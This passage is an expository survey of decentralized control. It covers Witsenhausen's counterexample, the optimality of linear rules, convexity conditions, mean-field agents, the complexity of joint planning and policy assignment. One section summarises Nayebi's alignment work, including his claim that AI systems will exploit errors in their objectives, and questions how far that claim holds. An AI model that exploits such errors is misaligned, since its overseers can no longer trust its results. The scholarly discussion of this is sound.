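A team that improves one rule at a time can also get stuck. Suppose controller 2 multiplies its measurement by a constant. Controller 1's cost is then quadratic in x₁, so its best reply is a linear rule. Controller 2's best reply to a linear rule is also linear. At either of the two best linear pairs, neither controller can lower the cost by changing only its own rule, but they could cut it by more than four fifths by changing both rules at the same time.

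Searching over every pair of rules is not an easy way to solve the problem. Computer scientists have proved that a discrete version is computationally intractable in general, under the usual assumptions about what computers can do quickly.

### How bad linear rules can be, and how good simple ones are

The gap between 0.96 and 0.167 is specific to the standard case. Mitter and Sahai showed in 1999 that rules that round the state to several levels can outperform linear rules by an arbitrarily large factor, depending on k and σ (reported in Grover, Park and Sahai, 2010, *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample*).

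*Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* (Grover and Sahai, 2010) gives a short proof for bounded noise. Suppose the noise never exceeds a in magnitude, and controller 1 rounds the state to levels 2a apart. It never moves the state by more than a, and controller 2 always identifies the level correctly, so the cost is at most k²a². If controller 1 is linear instead and its root-mean-square input is at least half that of x₀, the cost is at least k²σ²/4. If the input is smaller, x₁ stays large enough that the remaining error is at least σ²/(σ² + 4), which is close to 1 when σ is large. As σ grows and k shrinks, the rounding cost goes to zero, and the ratio of the linear cost to the rounding cost grows without limit in both cases.

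Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so the levels must be far enough apart to make mistakes rare. For k = 0.01 and σ = 500, Grover and colleagues place them about 9.9 apart and obtain a cost of 0.00089. The best linear pair has a cost of almost 1, over a thousand times as much.

Grover and colleagues also estimated how far such rules are from the unknown optimum by finding a lower bound, a cost that no pair of rules can beat. In the example with σ = 500, their bound is 0.00032, so the best possible rules cost at least about a third as much as rounding. Over all values of k and σ, they found numerically that regularly spaced levels never cost more than eight times the lower bound. If the controllers instead handle a list of independent numbers together, rounding costs at most 4.45 times the optimum in the limit of a long list. Combining linear rules with a more elaborate coding method from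 information theory lowers that factor to 1.3.

Such a bound comes from the limited information that can pass through a noisy measurement. One version, in Grover and Sahai's paper, starts by treating u₂ as an estimate of x₀. If the average of u₁² is P, then x₁ cannot have a standard deviation above σ + √P. For noise of variance 1, information theory then implies that no estimate of x₀ can have an average squared error below

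κ = σ²/((σ + √P)² + 1).

Since the root-mean-square difference between x₁ and x₀ is only √P, the root-mean-square error in estimating x₁ is at least √κ − √P. Controller 1 can reduce this error by increasing P, but that raises its control cost, k²P. In the standard case, the lowest possible sum of the two costs is about 0.028, a sixth of the best cost that searches have found. The bound therefore leaves open whether rules with much lower costs exist, though the searches have all reached similar costs.

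### When linear rules are optimal: the claim of 2026

Witsenhausen's example did not settle which values of k and σ make linear rules optimal. In a 2026 preprint, Lu and Li claim to have found the exact boundary, a critical value k_c for each σ. They say that a linear pair is optimal and essentially unique if k is at least k_c, and that every optimal rule for controller 1 is nonlinear if k is smaller.

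For σ up to one half, k_c is zero, so linear rules are optimal however cheap it is to move the state. For larger σ,

k_c = (2 − q)√(1 − q²),

where q is the one number between 0 and 1 that satisfies σ²q(2 − q)(1 + q)² = 1. At σ = 1 this gives a k_c of about 1.57, and at σ = 5 about 1.98. It approaches 2 as σ grows but never reaches it. The standard case, with k = 0.2, is therefore far inside the nonlinear region.

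In the linear region, Lu and Li also give the rules. The scaling factor α is the one solution between 0 and 1 of

k²(1 − α) = α/(1 + α²σ²)²,

which a computer finds in an instant, and controller 2 multiplies its measurement by α²σ²/(1 + α²σ²). For σ = 5 and k at or above the boundary, controller 1 removes less than 0.04 per cent of x₀. Linear rules are optimal there because moving the state costs so much that controller 1 should do practically nothing.

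The proof covers both sides of the boundary. To show that linear rules fail below it, Lu and Li start with a linear pair and change it only for values of x₀ above some very high threshold T. Controller 1 moves all those values to a single point cT, and controller 2 treats any measurement near cT as meaning exactly cT. This adds one level to the linear rule, far out in the tail.

The change lowers the expected cost if two conditions hold. First, moving the state to cT must cost less than the old rule for the same values, which requires (c − 1)² < 1 − α. Second, cT must lie far enough out that ordinary values of x₁ plus noise hardly ever land near it, which requires c² > α² + 1/σ². In the standard case with α = 0.958, any c between 1 and 1.2 satisfies both, so the new level improves on the linear pair. With c above 1, controller 1 moves some of these values away from zero to make them easier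 to recognize.

Lu and Li must also show that no nonlinear rule can beat the linear rules when k is at or above k_c. They compare the bell-curve distribution of x₁ that a linear rule produces with every other distribution that controller 1 could create. A different distribution may help controller 2 estimate x₁, but creating it requires additional movement. Lu and Li prove a limit on how much the estimate can improve for a given amount of movement. When k is at or above k_c, the improvement never outweighs the additional movement. Both arguments therefore give the same boundary.

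#### What "tame" means

Below the boundary, Lu and Li go further and claim that no optimal rule for controller 1 is *tame*, a term from a branch of geometry that studies functions that don't oscillate forever. A function is tame if it belongs to a family of functions and shapes in which every describable set of numbers consists of finitely many points and intervals. Polynomials, exponentials and staircases with finitely many steps are tame, but the sine function on the whole number line is not, because it crosses zero infinitely often.

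If x₁ is a tame function of x₀ and the ratio x₁/x₀ stays within limits, the ratio must approach a single value as x₀ grows. Lu and Li prove that for an optimal rule below the boundary, the ratio stays within limits but keeps swinging between a higher and a lower value, however large x₀ becomes. If it did approach a single value, the rule would look linear far out in the tail, and by the argument about the added level, one more level there would improve it.

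This excludes every staircase with finitely many steps, since x₁ stays constant beyond the last step and the ratio falls to zero. It also excludes an endless staircase with equal steps, even though that staircase is not tame, because its ratio approaches 1. A staircase whose steps keep growing in proportion to x₀ would at least meet the condition on the ratio. More generally, no tame family of rules with a fixed number of adjustable parameters can contain the exact optimum, so neural networks of fixed size with the usual activation functions cannot represent it exactly.

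#### How much the result settles

The paper is a preprint, and other mathematicians have yet to confirm the proof. Lu and Li acknowledge that AI tools helped them expand their arguments into detailed derivations, and they promise a more polished version. Their numerical tests are consistent with the claim. They searched for an improvement on the best linear pair at 192 combinations of k and σ and found one at 39 of them, all below the boundary. They found none at the 86 points above the boundary. They also found none at the other 67 points below it, although the theorem implies that improvements exist there. Lu and Li suggest that these improvements may come from values of x₀ so rare that a search misses them.

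A calculation in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* has the same ambiguity. For k = 1 and σ = 1, it produced rules almost identical to the best linear ones, and the difference in cost was small enough to be numerical error. According to Lu and Li's formula, the exact optimum at that point is nonlinear, because a linear optimum would require k to be at least 1.57. Both results can be correct if the nonlinear part matters only for very rare values.

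The boundary therefore marks where the optimal rule changes from linear to nonlinear, but not how much nonlinear rules lower the cost. Just below it the reduction may be negligible, while at k = 0.2 it is very large. *Finite Model Approximations and Asymptotic Optimality of Quantized Policies* (2015) shows that staircase rules, which have finitely many levels, can come as close to the optimal cost as desired in Witsenhausen's problem, so an engineer can use one without any loss that matters in practice.

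Textbooks and surveys usually describe the problem as unsolved. If the proof holds, the problem is solved for k at or above k_c, where the optimal rules and their cost are known for any k and σ. Below the boundary, including the standard case, an optimal pair exists, but neither the pair nor its exact cost is known. Lu and Li have shown that no formula built from the usual tame functions can describe the optimal pair there. They conjecture that the same complexity will make it hard to find matching lower bounds, which would leave numerical approximation as the practical method.

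Shortly before, in September 2026, a paper by Quanyan Zhu had examined whether small changes to the linear solution can reduce its cost. According to Lu and Li, his criterion shows when the linear solution is stable against such changes, but not when it is the best overall. In a non-convex problem like this one, a solution can be better than all nearby ones but worse than a very different one.

### More than two controllers

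Zhu and Başar extend the problem to a line of controllers. The first measures x₀ exactly, and each of the others has only a noisy measurement of the state its predecessor left. The objective penalizes every input except the last controller's. A controller in the middle has to decode the previous one's signal and pass the information on to the next with a single input.

They restrict all controllers except the last to linear rules, which makes the problem solvable. Each controller then needs to consider only the variance of the state it receives, not the details of what happened earlier. With three controllers, both paid inputs weighted at k = 0.2, σ = 5 and noise of variance 1 at each measurement, the search found three solutions that small changes cannot improve:

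- The first controller cancels most of x₀ itself, at a total cost of 0.958.
- The first two do almost nothing and leave the work to the last, also at 0.958.
- The first two share the work, at a total cost of about 0.901.

Sharing is the best of these only in a narrow range, when σ is between about 4.7 and 5.3. Below that range, the first controller should do nearly everything, and above it the last one should. The best rules change abruptly at each end of the range. Sharing also stops being the best if there is a small penalty on the state after the first step, about 1 per cent of the penalty on the final error. If each controller had to find its rule by gradual adjustment, the team could easily keep a solution that was no longer the best.

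As the variance of x₀ grows, the cost of the best linear signalling approaches the cost of no signalling at all, for any number of controllers. This does not happen with nonlinear rules. If the middle one of three controllers does nothing, the other two are left with Witsenhausen's original problem, and moving x₀ to +4 or −4 gives a cost of 0.365 as before. This is far below 0.901, although nobody knows how much lower the cost would be with a good nonlinear rule for all three.

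### Is the problem only a toy?

After a symposium at MIT in November 2009, the control theorist John Doyle questioned whether the counterexample is very relevant to real systems. He argued, among other things, that engineers can usually install a separate communication channel. With a perfect channel, controller 1 would send x₀ to controller 2 and the difficulty would disappear. Rotkowitz and Lall had shown more generally that linear rules are optimal when such channels are extremely fast, perfectly reliable and unlimited in capacity.

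Grover and Sahai replied that no real channel is like that. They cited Martins, who showed in 2006 that the problem remains hard with an imperfect channel, and that nonlinear rules that ignore the channel can beat linear rules that use it. In a companion paper, Grover and Sahai found that for any channel of finite capacity, nonlinear rules can outperform linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor.

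For example, suppose that, with the standard values, the channel gives controller 2 a second measurement, of x₀ itself, also with noise of variance 1. The cost of the best linear pair falls from 0.96 to about 0.41. Rounding to multiples of 7 has a cost of 0.186 without using the channel. Grover and Sahai explain that a linear rule uses the channel mainly to send the leading digits of x₀, which controller 2 can already read from its own measurement. A better design would use the channel to send the finer detail that controller 2 lacks, but such a design is also nonlinear.

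Doyle also argued that engineers rarely know that noise is Gaussian and need not minimize the average cost. Rotkowitz had considered a different criterion, the largest possible ratio of the cost to the combined size of x₀ and the noise. Under this criterion, linear rules are optimal and easy to find, and the designer does not need to know any probabilities.

Grover and Sahai object that this prepares for disturbances of every possible size, while engineers normally know roughly how large the noise can be. They keep the worst case but assume that the noise stays between −√3 and √3, leave x₀ unrestricted, and no longer divide the cost by the size of the disturbances. If controller 1 rounds to levels 2√3 apart, it never moves the state by more than √3, and controller 2 never makes a mistake. The cost is then at most 3k², which is 0.12 for k = 0.2. A linear pair can keep its worst case finite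 only if controller 1 does nothing and controller 2 subtracts its measurement without scaling it. Its worst-case cost is then 3, which is 25 times that of rounding at k = 0.2, and the advantage of rounding grows as k shrinks. If controller 1 switches to doing nothing when k exceeds 1, the worst-case cost is never more than about 17 times that of the best possible rule.

The need to signal therefore does not depend on Gaussian noise, averages or the absence of a channel, but it does depend on how heavily control action is penalized. If Lu and Li are right, linear rules are optimal in the original problem for any σ when k is 2 or more, and Doyle's doubts are justified for such systems. The counterexample matters most where a controller can influence the state with little penalty and the next controller's errors are heavily penalized.

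Both sides of this dispute also assume that the two controllers agree on their rules beforehand. The staircase is of little use without this agreement. Suppose controller 1 rounds to multiples of 7, while controller 2 expects the levels halfway between them. Controller 2 is then wrong by at least 3.5 every time, and the cost rises from 0.186 to about 12.4. If controller 2 does not know which levels to expect, it would do better to subtract its raw measurement, which leaves an average squared error of 1 whatever controller 1 does.

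## When separate controllers can match a central one, and what the other cases cost to compute

Witsenhausen's 1968 problem is hard because controller 2 observes the effect of controller 1's action without knowing the measurement that action was based on. In *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems*, Ho and Chu (1972) described a large class of problems without this difficulty.

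### Knowing what earlier controllers knew

Ho and Chu treat a controller that acts several times as several members of a team, one for each action. A member *precedes* another if its action affects what the other observes, directly or through other members. The information structure is *partially nested* if every member knows everything its predecessors knew when they acted. Members who do not affect each other need not share anything.

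Suppose controller 1 measures y₁ and sets u₁ by a rule the team has agreed on. Controller 2 has a sensor that reads x + u₁ + v, where v is noise. It also receives y₁, so it can compute u₁ from the rule and subtract it, leaving x + v. Controller 1's rule doesn't affect x + v, so controller 1 cannot make it more informative. As *A Convex Information Relaxation for Constrained Decentralized Control Design Problems* (2017) puts it, partial nestedness "eliminates the incentive to signal".

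Once every member has subtracted its predecessors' actions, nobody's information depends on anyone's behaviour, and the team is called *static*. The economist Roy Radner had already solved the static case for Gaussian uncertainty, linear measurements and a quadratic cost. The expected cost is then strictly convex in the rules, so if no member can lower it by changing only its own rule, the set of rules is optimal. The optimal rules are also linear. Ho and Chu's subtraction extends both results to partially nested teams.

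The best separate rules may still do worse than a central controller. Let x be a bell-curve quantity with variance 1, and let two offices each measure it with independent noise of variance 1. They choose u₁ and u₂ to minimize the average of

(x − u₁ − u₂)² + u₁² + u₂².

Each office does best by setting its input to one fifth of its own measurement, which gives a cost of 0.60. A central office with both measurements would set each input to one ninth of their sum, for a cost of 0.556. The separate offices do slightly worse because neither can adjust its input to the other's measurement.

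If effort carries no penalty, the gap disappears. The central office's best estimate of x is a third of the sum of the measurements. Each separate office can use a third of its own measurement as its input, and the two inputs add up to that estimate.

The subtraction works for any cost function and doesn't need Gaussian noise, but the linear optimum depends on a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise. Mahajan and colleagues note that little is known about partially nested teams outside the linear, quadratic and Gaussian case.

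Ho and Chu also warn that the method may fail when several teams have different payoffs. A player may then gain by randomizing, and if it does, someone who knows everything the player knew cannot deduce what it did.

Extra communication can destroy partial nestedness. If controller 1 sends controller 2 its action but not the measurements behind it, controller 2's information depends on that action but does not include those measurements. *Joint Communication-Control Strategy Optimization with Partially Nested Information Structures* gives two conditions that, together with the other assumptions of its model, prevent this. Controllers must not store or share inputs that have no effect on the plant, and every input that does affect the plant must also affect at least one other controller's next measurement.

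Without the first condition, the best rules may be nonlinear, or there may be no best rules. Suppose one controller has an input that doesn't affect the plant and carries a small penalty, but that another controller can read exactly. The first controller can use this input to send its measurement divided by a thousand, or by a million. Dividing by a larger number always lowers the penalty and conveys the same information, so no choice is best.

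### A condition that makes the search convex

Ho and Chu's condition concerns what each controller knows. *A Characterization of Convex Problems in Decentralized Control* (Rotkowitz and Lall, 2005) gives a condition on the plant and the permitted controllers that makes the search for the best linear rules convex.

Let G describe how the inputs affect the measurements, and let K describe how the controllers turn measurements into inputs. S is the set of all K that respect the limits on who may use which measurement. S is *quadratically invariant* under G if

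KGK is in S for every K in S.

The product KGK describes a path in which one controller responds to a measurement, the plant carries the effect to another sensor, and a second controller responds to that sensor's reading. The condition requires that the second controller also be allowed direct access to any information that reaches it by this path.

The condition fails for two subsystems whose controllers each read only their own sensor if controller 2's input affects sensor 1. Controller 1 then responds, through the plant, to what sensor 2 measured, although S does not let it read sensor 2. The condition holds if controller 1 may also read sensor 2 and nothing controller 1 does affects subsystem 2. It also holds for a longer chain in which effects travel only downstream and every controller can read all the sensors upstream of it.

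Rotkowitz and Lall prove that when each controller reads only its own subsystem, the condition holds only if no subsystem affects any other. For limits on which sensors each controller can read, a computer can test the condition by checking every combination of two controllers and two sensors. With thirty controllers and thirty sensors, that is 810,000 combinations, far fewer than the test for fixed modes requires.

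The condition makes the problem convex through a change of variables. The controllers' actions affect later measurements, which affect later actions, and so on, so the cost depends on K in a complicated way. The designer can instead work with the total response

Q = K + KGK + KGKGK + …

The closed-loop behaviour has the form T₁ − T₂QT₃, where the T's do not depend on the controllers, so any norm of it is a convex function of Q. If S is quadratically invariant, every term of the sum is in S, and Q is in S exactly when K is. The designer can therefore find the best Q in S and calculate K from it. If the plant is unstable, the designer must start from a permitted controller that stabilizes the plant and is itself stable.

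The result holds for any norm, in continuous or discrete time. It assumes a linear, time-invariant plant, and the search covers only linear controllers.

Lessard and Lall (2016), in *Convexity of Decentralized Controller Synthesis*, proved the converse, that the permitted values of the new variable form a convex set only if the problem is quadratically invariant. This change of variables therefore cannot make other problems convex, though a designer might still find the optimum by another method.

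If a problem fails the test, *On the Nearest Quadratically Invariant Information Constraint* (2011) covers how to find the closest set of information limits that passes. A set that allows the controllers more measurements gives a lower bound on the real controllers' cost, and a set that allows fewer gives rules they can use.

### Messages that outrun effects

In *A Simple Condition for the Convexity of Optimal Control over Networks*, Rotkowitz, Cogill and Lall study networks in which subsystems affect one another after a delay and their controllers exchange measurements after another delay. They assume that controllers relay messages by the fastest route. The problem is then quadratically invariant if, for every pair of subsystems, a message takes no longer to travel from one to the other than an effect does. When each controller can read its own sensor immediately, this condition is also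 necessary.

Suppose three subsystems are arranged in a row, and an effect takes three steps to travel from one to the next, while a message between neighboring controllers takes two. Controller 1's measurement then reaches controller 3 after four steps. Controller 1's response to that measurement affects subsystem 3 only after six steps, when controller 3 already has the measurement.

If a message takes four steps per link, the effect still arrives after six steps, but the measurement arrives after eight. In the two steps between, controller 3 can get information about the measurement only through the effect of controller 1's action. Using that action as a signal can then improve performance, and the search is no longer convex.

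| Effect, per link | Message, per link | Effect, end to end | Message, end to end | Convex? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 2 steps | 6 steps | 4 steps | Yes |
| 3 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps | 8 steps | No |
| 3 steps | 2 steps | 3 steps, by a direct link | 4 steps | No |

In the last row, messages travel between neighbours faster than effects do, but the ends of the chain also affect each other directly. Rotkowitz and colleagues give a similar example on a square grid, where messages follow the edges while effects travel in straight lines, so messages must be about 41 per cent faster than effects.

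Slow computation relaxes the condition. Suppose effects take three steps per link and messages take four, as in the second row, but each controller also needs two steps to compute its response. The effect of controller 1's response now reaches the far end after eight steps, no earlier than the measurement does, so the search is convex again. The added delay makes the best rules easier to find but does not improve the controllers' performance.

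Aircraft in formation easily meet the condition because their radio signals travel much faster than the disturbances they cause one another through the air, which move at about the speed of sound. Firms or offices could easily fail it, because a shortage at one might reach another before any explanation does.

Even when the search is convex, delay lowers performance. Consider a quantity that receives an independent random shock of variance 1 at every step, and a controller that can change it without penalty. With immediate measurements, the controller can keep the variance at 1. If its measurements arrive four steps late, the five most recent shocks are always uncorrected, so the lowest possible variance is 5.

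### Planning from what everyone knows

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis developed a method for controllers that share some information and keep the rest private. They imagine a coordinator who sees only the common information. At each step the coordinator gives every controller a *prescription*, a rule for turning its private information into an action. The coordinator is a single decision-maker who remembers everything they have seen, so dynamic programming works again.

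The coordinator's choice depends only on information that all the controllers share, so each controller can compute that choice and apply the prescription meant for it, without anyone acting as coordinator.

The two devices that share a channel show how this works. Let a transmission cost 1 and a delivered packet earn 3. Suppose that, given the shared record, each device independently holds a packet with probability p. If the coordinator tells just one device to send any packet it has, the average net reward is 2p. If it tells both, the average is 4p − 6p², because they sometimes collide. To maximize the reward for the current step, the coordinator should let both send if p is below one third and only one if p is higher. If it tells device 1 to send and the channel stays silent, everyone learns that device 1 has no packet, and the coordinator plans the next step accordingly.

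The method assumes that all the controllers know the model and have identical common records. It also takes a lot of computation when they keep much of their information private. A controller with ten possible private observations and two actions has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible prescriptions at each step. If the controllers share nothing, the coordinator receives no information and has to choose the entire plan in advance.

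When quantities vary continuously, describing the coordinator's belief may take infinitely many numbers. *Joint Communication-Control Strategy Optimization with Partially Nested Information Structures* avoids this for linear plants with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs. If the information stays partially nested and the paper's two conditions hold, the coordinator can find the best rules from Riccati equations, the standard equations for the gains of a central controller. This works when the team fixes in advance who will share what. If controllers decide what to share based on what they observe, the problem is harder, though still easier than planning over complete beliefs.

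### Many small agents

Large populations can be simpler than small ones if each agent is affected by the others only through their average. In the *mean-field* approach, which Huang, Caines and Malhamé helped to develop, a designer guesses how the average will move over time, works out each agent's best response, and revises the guess until the responses together reproduce it. With many agents and independent disturbances, the true average stays close to the calculated one, so the agents don't have to measure it.

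Whether this leads to a social optimum depends on what each agent minimizes. Suppose an agent that uses an amount u of a shared road gains u − u²/2 but loses u times the average use. In a large population, self-interested agents take the average as given and each chooses u = 1/2, for a net gain of 0.125. If all chose 1/3, each would gain 0.167. This gap does not shrink as the population grows, because each agent's effect on the average becomes negligible but falls on proportionally more people.

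Agents will choose 1/3 if they also count the harm they do to others, or if they are self-interested but pay a price equal to that harm. Huang, Caines and Malhamé showed that, for linear agents with a shared quadratic cost, local rules under which agents count this harm themselves come close to the social optimum as the population grows.

Khatana, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Networked Control and Mean Field Problems Under Diagonal Dominance*, study agents that do not affect one another physically but share a cost that penalizes each agent's deviation from the group average. In the limit of a large population, each agent can ignore the average and regulate its own output from its own measurements, and no controller in the class the paper considers does better.

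In the simplest version, the outputs of n agents vary independently around zero with variance 1. An agent's deviation from the group average then has variance 1 − 1/n, which is 0.9 for ten agents and 0.999 for a thousand. Reducing an agent's own variation is therefore almost the same as reducing its deviation from the group average. This calculation would fail if one disturbance affected all the agents.

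The theorem allows agents to differ, as long as the strength of each agent's own dynamics is bounded. It also requires that each controller's combined response to other agents' signals be at most α times its response to its own agent's signals, where α grows more slowly than √n and n is the number of agents. The bound on the average's influence on a fixed group is proportional to (1 + α)/√n, so if α is constant, the bound falls by a factor of ten when the population grows from 100 to 10,000.

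The limit on α applies to every controller in the comparison, including central ones, so the theorem does not rule out a better central controller with much stronger links between agents. Khatana and colleagues list power networks, traffic and social networks as systems with mainly local dynamics, but the theorem would cover such a system only if its parts were coupled through the cost alone.

### The cost of computing a joint plan

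Outside these cases, even a designer with a complete model may be unable to compute the best rules. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis studied a version of Witsenhausen's problem in which every quantity takes finitely many values. They proved that deciding whether some pair of rules keeps the cost below a given limit is *NP-complete*. A computer can quickly check a proposed pair, but a fast method for finding one in every case would also yield fast methods for thousands of other problems that computer scientists have failed to solve quickly.

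Rotkowitz and Lall also cite Blondel and Tsitsiklis, who showed that finding constant local gains that stabilize a plant is NP-complete. This is consistent with the theorem on fixed modes, because that theorem allows controllers to have memory.

Bernstein and colleagues considered two agents that act over a fixed number of steps, receive separate observations and share one reward. The plant has finitely many states and moves between them at random. Finding the best joint plan is *NEXP-complete*, which is harder than NP-complete. Computer scientists have proved that no method can solve every problem in this class in time that grows polynomially with its size, but they only suspect this for NP-complete problems.

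The number of possible plans gives an idea of the difficulty. In a small example, each agent has two actions and two possible observations. It acts once before observing anything, then again after each observation. A three-step plan must specify an action for 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 situations, so each agent has 2⁷, or 128, possible plans. A five-step plan covers 31 situations, which gives 2³¹, or about 2.1 billion, plans.

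| Steps | Situations per agent | Plans per agent | Pairs of plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | about 1.1 billion |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion | about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

A computer that checked a billion pairs a second would need about 146 years for five steps.

A central controller that received both agents' observations and chose both actions would have even more plans, about 4.4 trillion for three steps. Its problem is still easier to solve, because it can plan backwards from the last step and discard poor choices as it goes, which two agents without a common belief cannot do.

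Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, mentions an exception from AI research. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a human and a robot both want to maximize the human's reward, but only the human initially knows what that reward is. Finding their best joint policy reduces to a single-agent planning problem, so it avoids the NEXP-complete bound.

These theorems concern the hardest cases. Partially nested and quadratically invariant problems are easier, and other problems may have useful structure that nobody has yet described. A nearly optimal plan may also be easy to find. In Witsenhausen's problem, for example, simple rounding achieves most of the possible improvement. Separate controllers may be able to perform almost as well as a central one even when it is very hard to compute how they should act.

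### Reaching agreement among many agents

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much a group of people and AI systems must communicate before they agree. There are N agents and M objectives, and each objective assigns a score between 0 and 1 to every possible state of the world. The agents do not know the state and may start with different beliefs about it. They exchange messages until, for each objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ.

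Nayebi's most general lower bound is that, for some objectives and starting beliefs, every method of communication requires at least a constant times

M N² log(1/ε)

bits. More computing power does not help. For five objectives, ten agents and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives about 3,300 bits, leaving out the unknown constant. With a hundred agents it gives a hundred times as many.

The bound grows polynomially, and ordinary computers could handle it for quite large groups. For eight billion agents and one objective, the formula gives nearly seven gigabytes per agent. The bound becomes exponential only if the number of objectives or agents is exponential, such as when there are as many objectives as possible states. Nayebi's conclusion that encoding all human values is intractable depends on there being that many separate values. His recommendation to agree on a short list of objectives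 follows more directly, since the bound grows in proportion to the number of objectives, M.

The number of possible states, D, matters more. The political theorist's ideal of people who argue in good faith until they agree has a mathematical counterpart in work by Aumann and Aaronson. Aumann proved that rational agents who start from the same beliefs cannot knowingly disagree. Aaronson showed that two such agents can come within ε of each other after a number of messages that does not depend on D. Nayebi drops the assumption of common starting beliefs, and his general procedure then needs up to a constant times

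M N² D + M³ N⁷/(ε²δ²)

messages. A state described by twenty yes-or-no facts has about a million possible values, and one described by a hundred has about 10³⁰. For a restricted class of procedures, in which agents first construct a common starting belief and no single message changes their beliefs too abruptly, Nayebi proves a lower bound that also grows in proportion to D.

Agents with limited computing power have to estimate one another's beliefs by sampling, and Nayebi's bound on the time becomes exponential. For two agents with common starting beliefs, a single objective and tolerances of one half, he calculates a bound of about 10 to the power of 10¹³. But this is an upper bound for one procedure, so a better one might be far quicker.

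He also proves a lower bound for such procedures. If two agents' beliefs differ by ν, they may need about 1/ν samples before they start to communicate. This number can be enormous when they disagree only about a very rare event. Nayebi infers that in large state spaces AI systems will inevitably exploit errors in their objectives, and that overseers should concentrate on the most dangerous situations. The theorem supports the advice about rare events, but it does not show that a system would find and exploit the errors that sampling misses.

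Nayebi calls his setting a best case. The agents are honest and update their beliefs rationally, and in the basic model every agent knows what kinds of information the others can have. They share the same objectives and disagree only about the expected scores. People who agree on how each plan would score on every objective may still prefer different plans because they weigh the objectives differently. The agents also do not act on a plant, so the bounds measure how hard it is to agree on estimates, not how hard it is to control the plant.

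### Designers who know only their own part

The methods for finding the best rules all assume that one designer knows the whole plant and designs every controller. Cédric Langbort and Jean-Charles Delvenne studied the case where each controller has its own designer, who knows only how the rest of the plant affects that controller's part. The designers share a goal but do not exchange their models. For a class of linear plants that change in discrete steps, Langbort and Delvenne proved that any design method under these limits produces, in the worst case, at least twice the optimal cost.

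A simple rule never does worse than that. Suppose each subsystem has its own input, and its designer uses that input to cancel everything that would move the subsystem away from zero at the next step. Each designer needs only their own part of the model and measurements of the subsystems that affect it. The whole plant reaches zero after one step, at a cost equal to the sum of the squared inputs. The optimal controllers could at best halve this cost, by canceling half of each expected deviation and accepting the other half.

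To see why designers cannot safely do better, suppose a disturbance in subsystem 2 is about to move subsystem 1 by 1 unit. If subsystem 1 affects nothing else, its controller should cancel half the deviation, for a total cost of 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5, compared with 1 for cancelling all of it. But if subsystem 1 affects subsystem 2 with a strength of 10, the remaining half moves subsystem 2 by 5 units at the next step, which raises the total cost to at least 13. The designer of controller 1 does not know which case applies, because the link belongs to the other designer's part of the model. Full cancellation is the safe choice, but it costs twice as much as necessary when the link is absent.

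In continuous time, Langbort and Delvenne found no limit on the possible loss. Consider

x₁' = 10x₂ + u₁,  x₂' = cx₁ + u₂,

where only the second designer knows c. If c is −10, the two influences make the state go round in a circle without growing. The best rules are then u₁ = −x₁ and u₂ = −x₂, at a cost of 1 from a starting deviation of size 1. If c is +10, the same rules let deviations grow at a rate of 9.

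To be safe, each designer could cancel the other subsystem's influence and then bring their own subsystem back to zero. When c is −10, the resulting cost is at least 10, while the best possible cost is 1. If both influences are ten times as strong, the resulting cost is at least 100, and the best is still 1. The controllers may measure the whole state in this example, so the loss comes only from designing them separately. For the discrete-time plants, Langbort and Delvenne also derived a minimum amount of information that designers must exchange about their parts of the plant to do better than the best method without communication.

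## Two policy authorities: each rule works alone and the pair diverges

In many countries one body sets taxes and public spending, and the central bank sets interest rates. By the 1960s economists were asking whether two such bodies could bring an economy to its targets if each adjusted its own instrument. The answer depends on which body responds to which problem. Each may follow a rule that would work if the other did nothing, yet together they can drive the economy away from its targets.

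### Counting targets and instruments

Economists call the quantities that policymakers want at particular values *targets*, and the inputs they can set *instruments*. The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen argued in 1952 that policymakers need at least as many instruments as independent targets to reach them all. In a linear model, each target adds an equation and each instrument adds an unknown. With too few instruments, as in the town with two shops and one subsidy, the equations usually have no solution.

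Counting instruments can mislead, because two instruments that affect every target in the same proportion can achieve no more than one. If a tax rise and an interest rate rise each cut spending by 1 and imports by 0.3, no combination of the two can cut imports and leave spending unchanged.

Tinbergen's rule also concerns only whether suitable settings exist. Mundell (1962), in *The Appropriate Use of Monetary and Fiscal Policy*, pointed out that it does not show whether a given way of adjusting the instruments will reach them. A planner who knows every effect can solve the equations and set both instruments at once, but when two bodies each watch one target, each has to find its setting by adjustment while the other is adjusting too.

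### Which instrument for which target

Mundell considered a country with a fixed exchange rate and no trade controls. Its targets are full employment without inflation and a zero balance of payments. Its instruments are the interest rate and the government's budget surplus. The *assignment problem* is to decide which instrument should respond to which target.

An example with invented numbers shows why the choice matters. Suppose that raising either instrument by one unit cuts domestic spending by 1, and that each unit cut from spending improves the balance of payments by 0.3 because people import less. Raising the interest rate by one unit also draws capital into the country, which improves the balance by another 0.3.

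The country starts at full employment with a payments deficit of 3. If the government uses the budget to correct the deficit, it must raise the surplus by 10, and spending falls by 10. The central bank then cuts the interest rate by 10 to restore employment. Imports return to their original level, but capital has left because of the lower interest rate, and the deficit is now 6. Another round raises the deficit to 12.

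With the opposite assignment, the central bank raises the interest rate by 5 to eliminate the deficit, and spending falls by 5. The government restores spending by reducing its surplus by 5. The deficit returns, but only to 1.5, because the higher interest rate still attracts capital. The deficit halves again in each round after that.

Mundell concluded that policymakers should pair each policy with the objective on which it has relatively the most influence. In the example, the interest rate affects spending (by 1) more than it affects the balance of payments (by 0.6). It should still be paired with the balance of payments, because the budget affects that balance by only 0.3 for the same effect on spending. Mundell added that the result does not depend on the two bodies taking turns.

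The argument relies on capital continuing to flow in while the interest rate stays high. *Fiscal and Monetary Policy for Internal and External Balance* describes a common criticism, that investors may instead move money once and then stop. In the example, the extra 0.3 would then eventually disappear. Both instruments would affect the two targets in the same proportion, so the country would have one instrument too few however it assigned them. Mundell allowed for one-off movements in a footnote, but only in addition to a continuing flow.

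### The same failure in algebra

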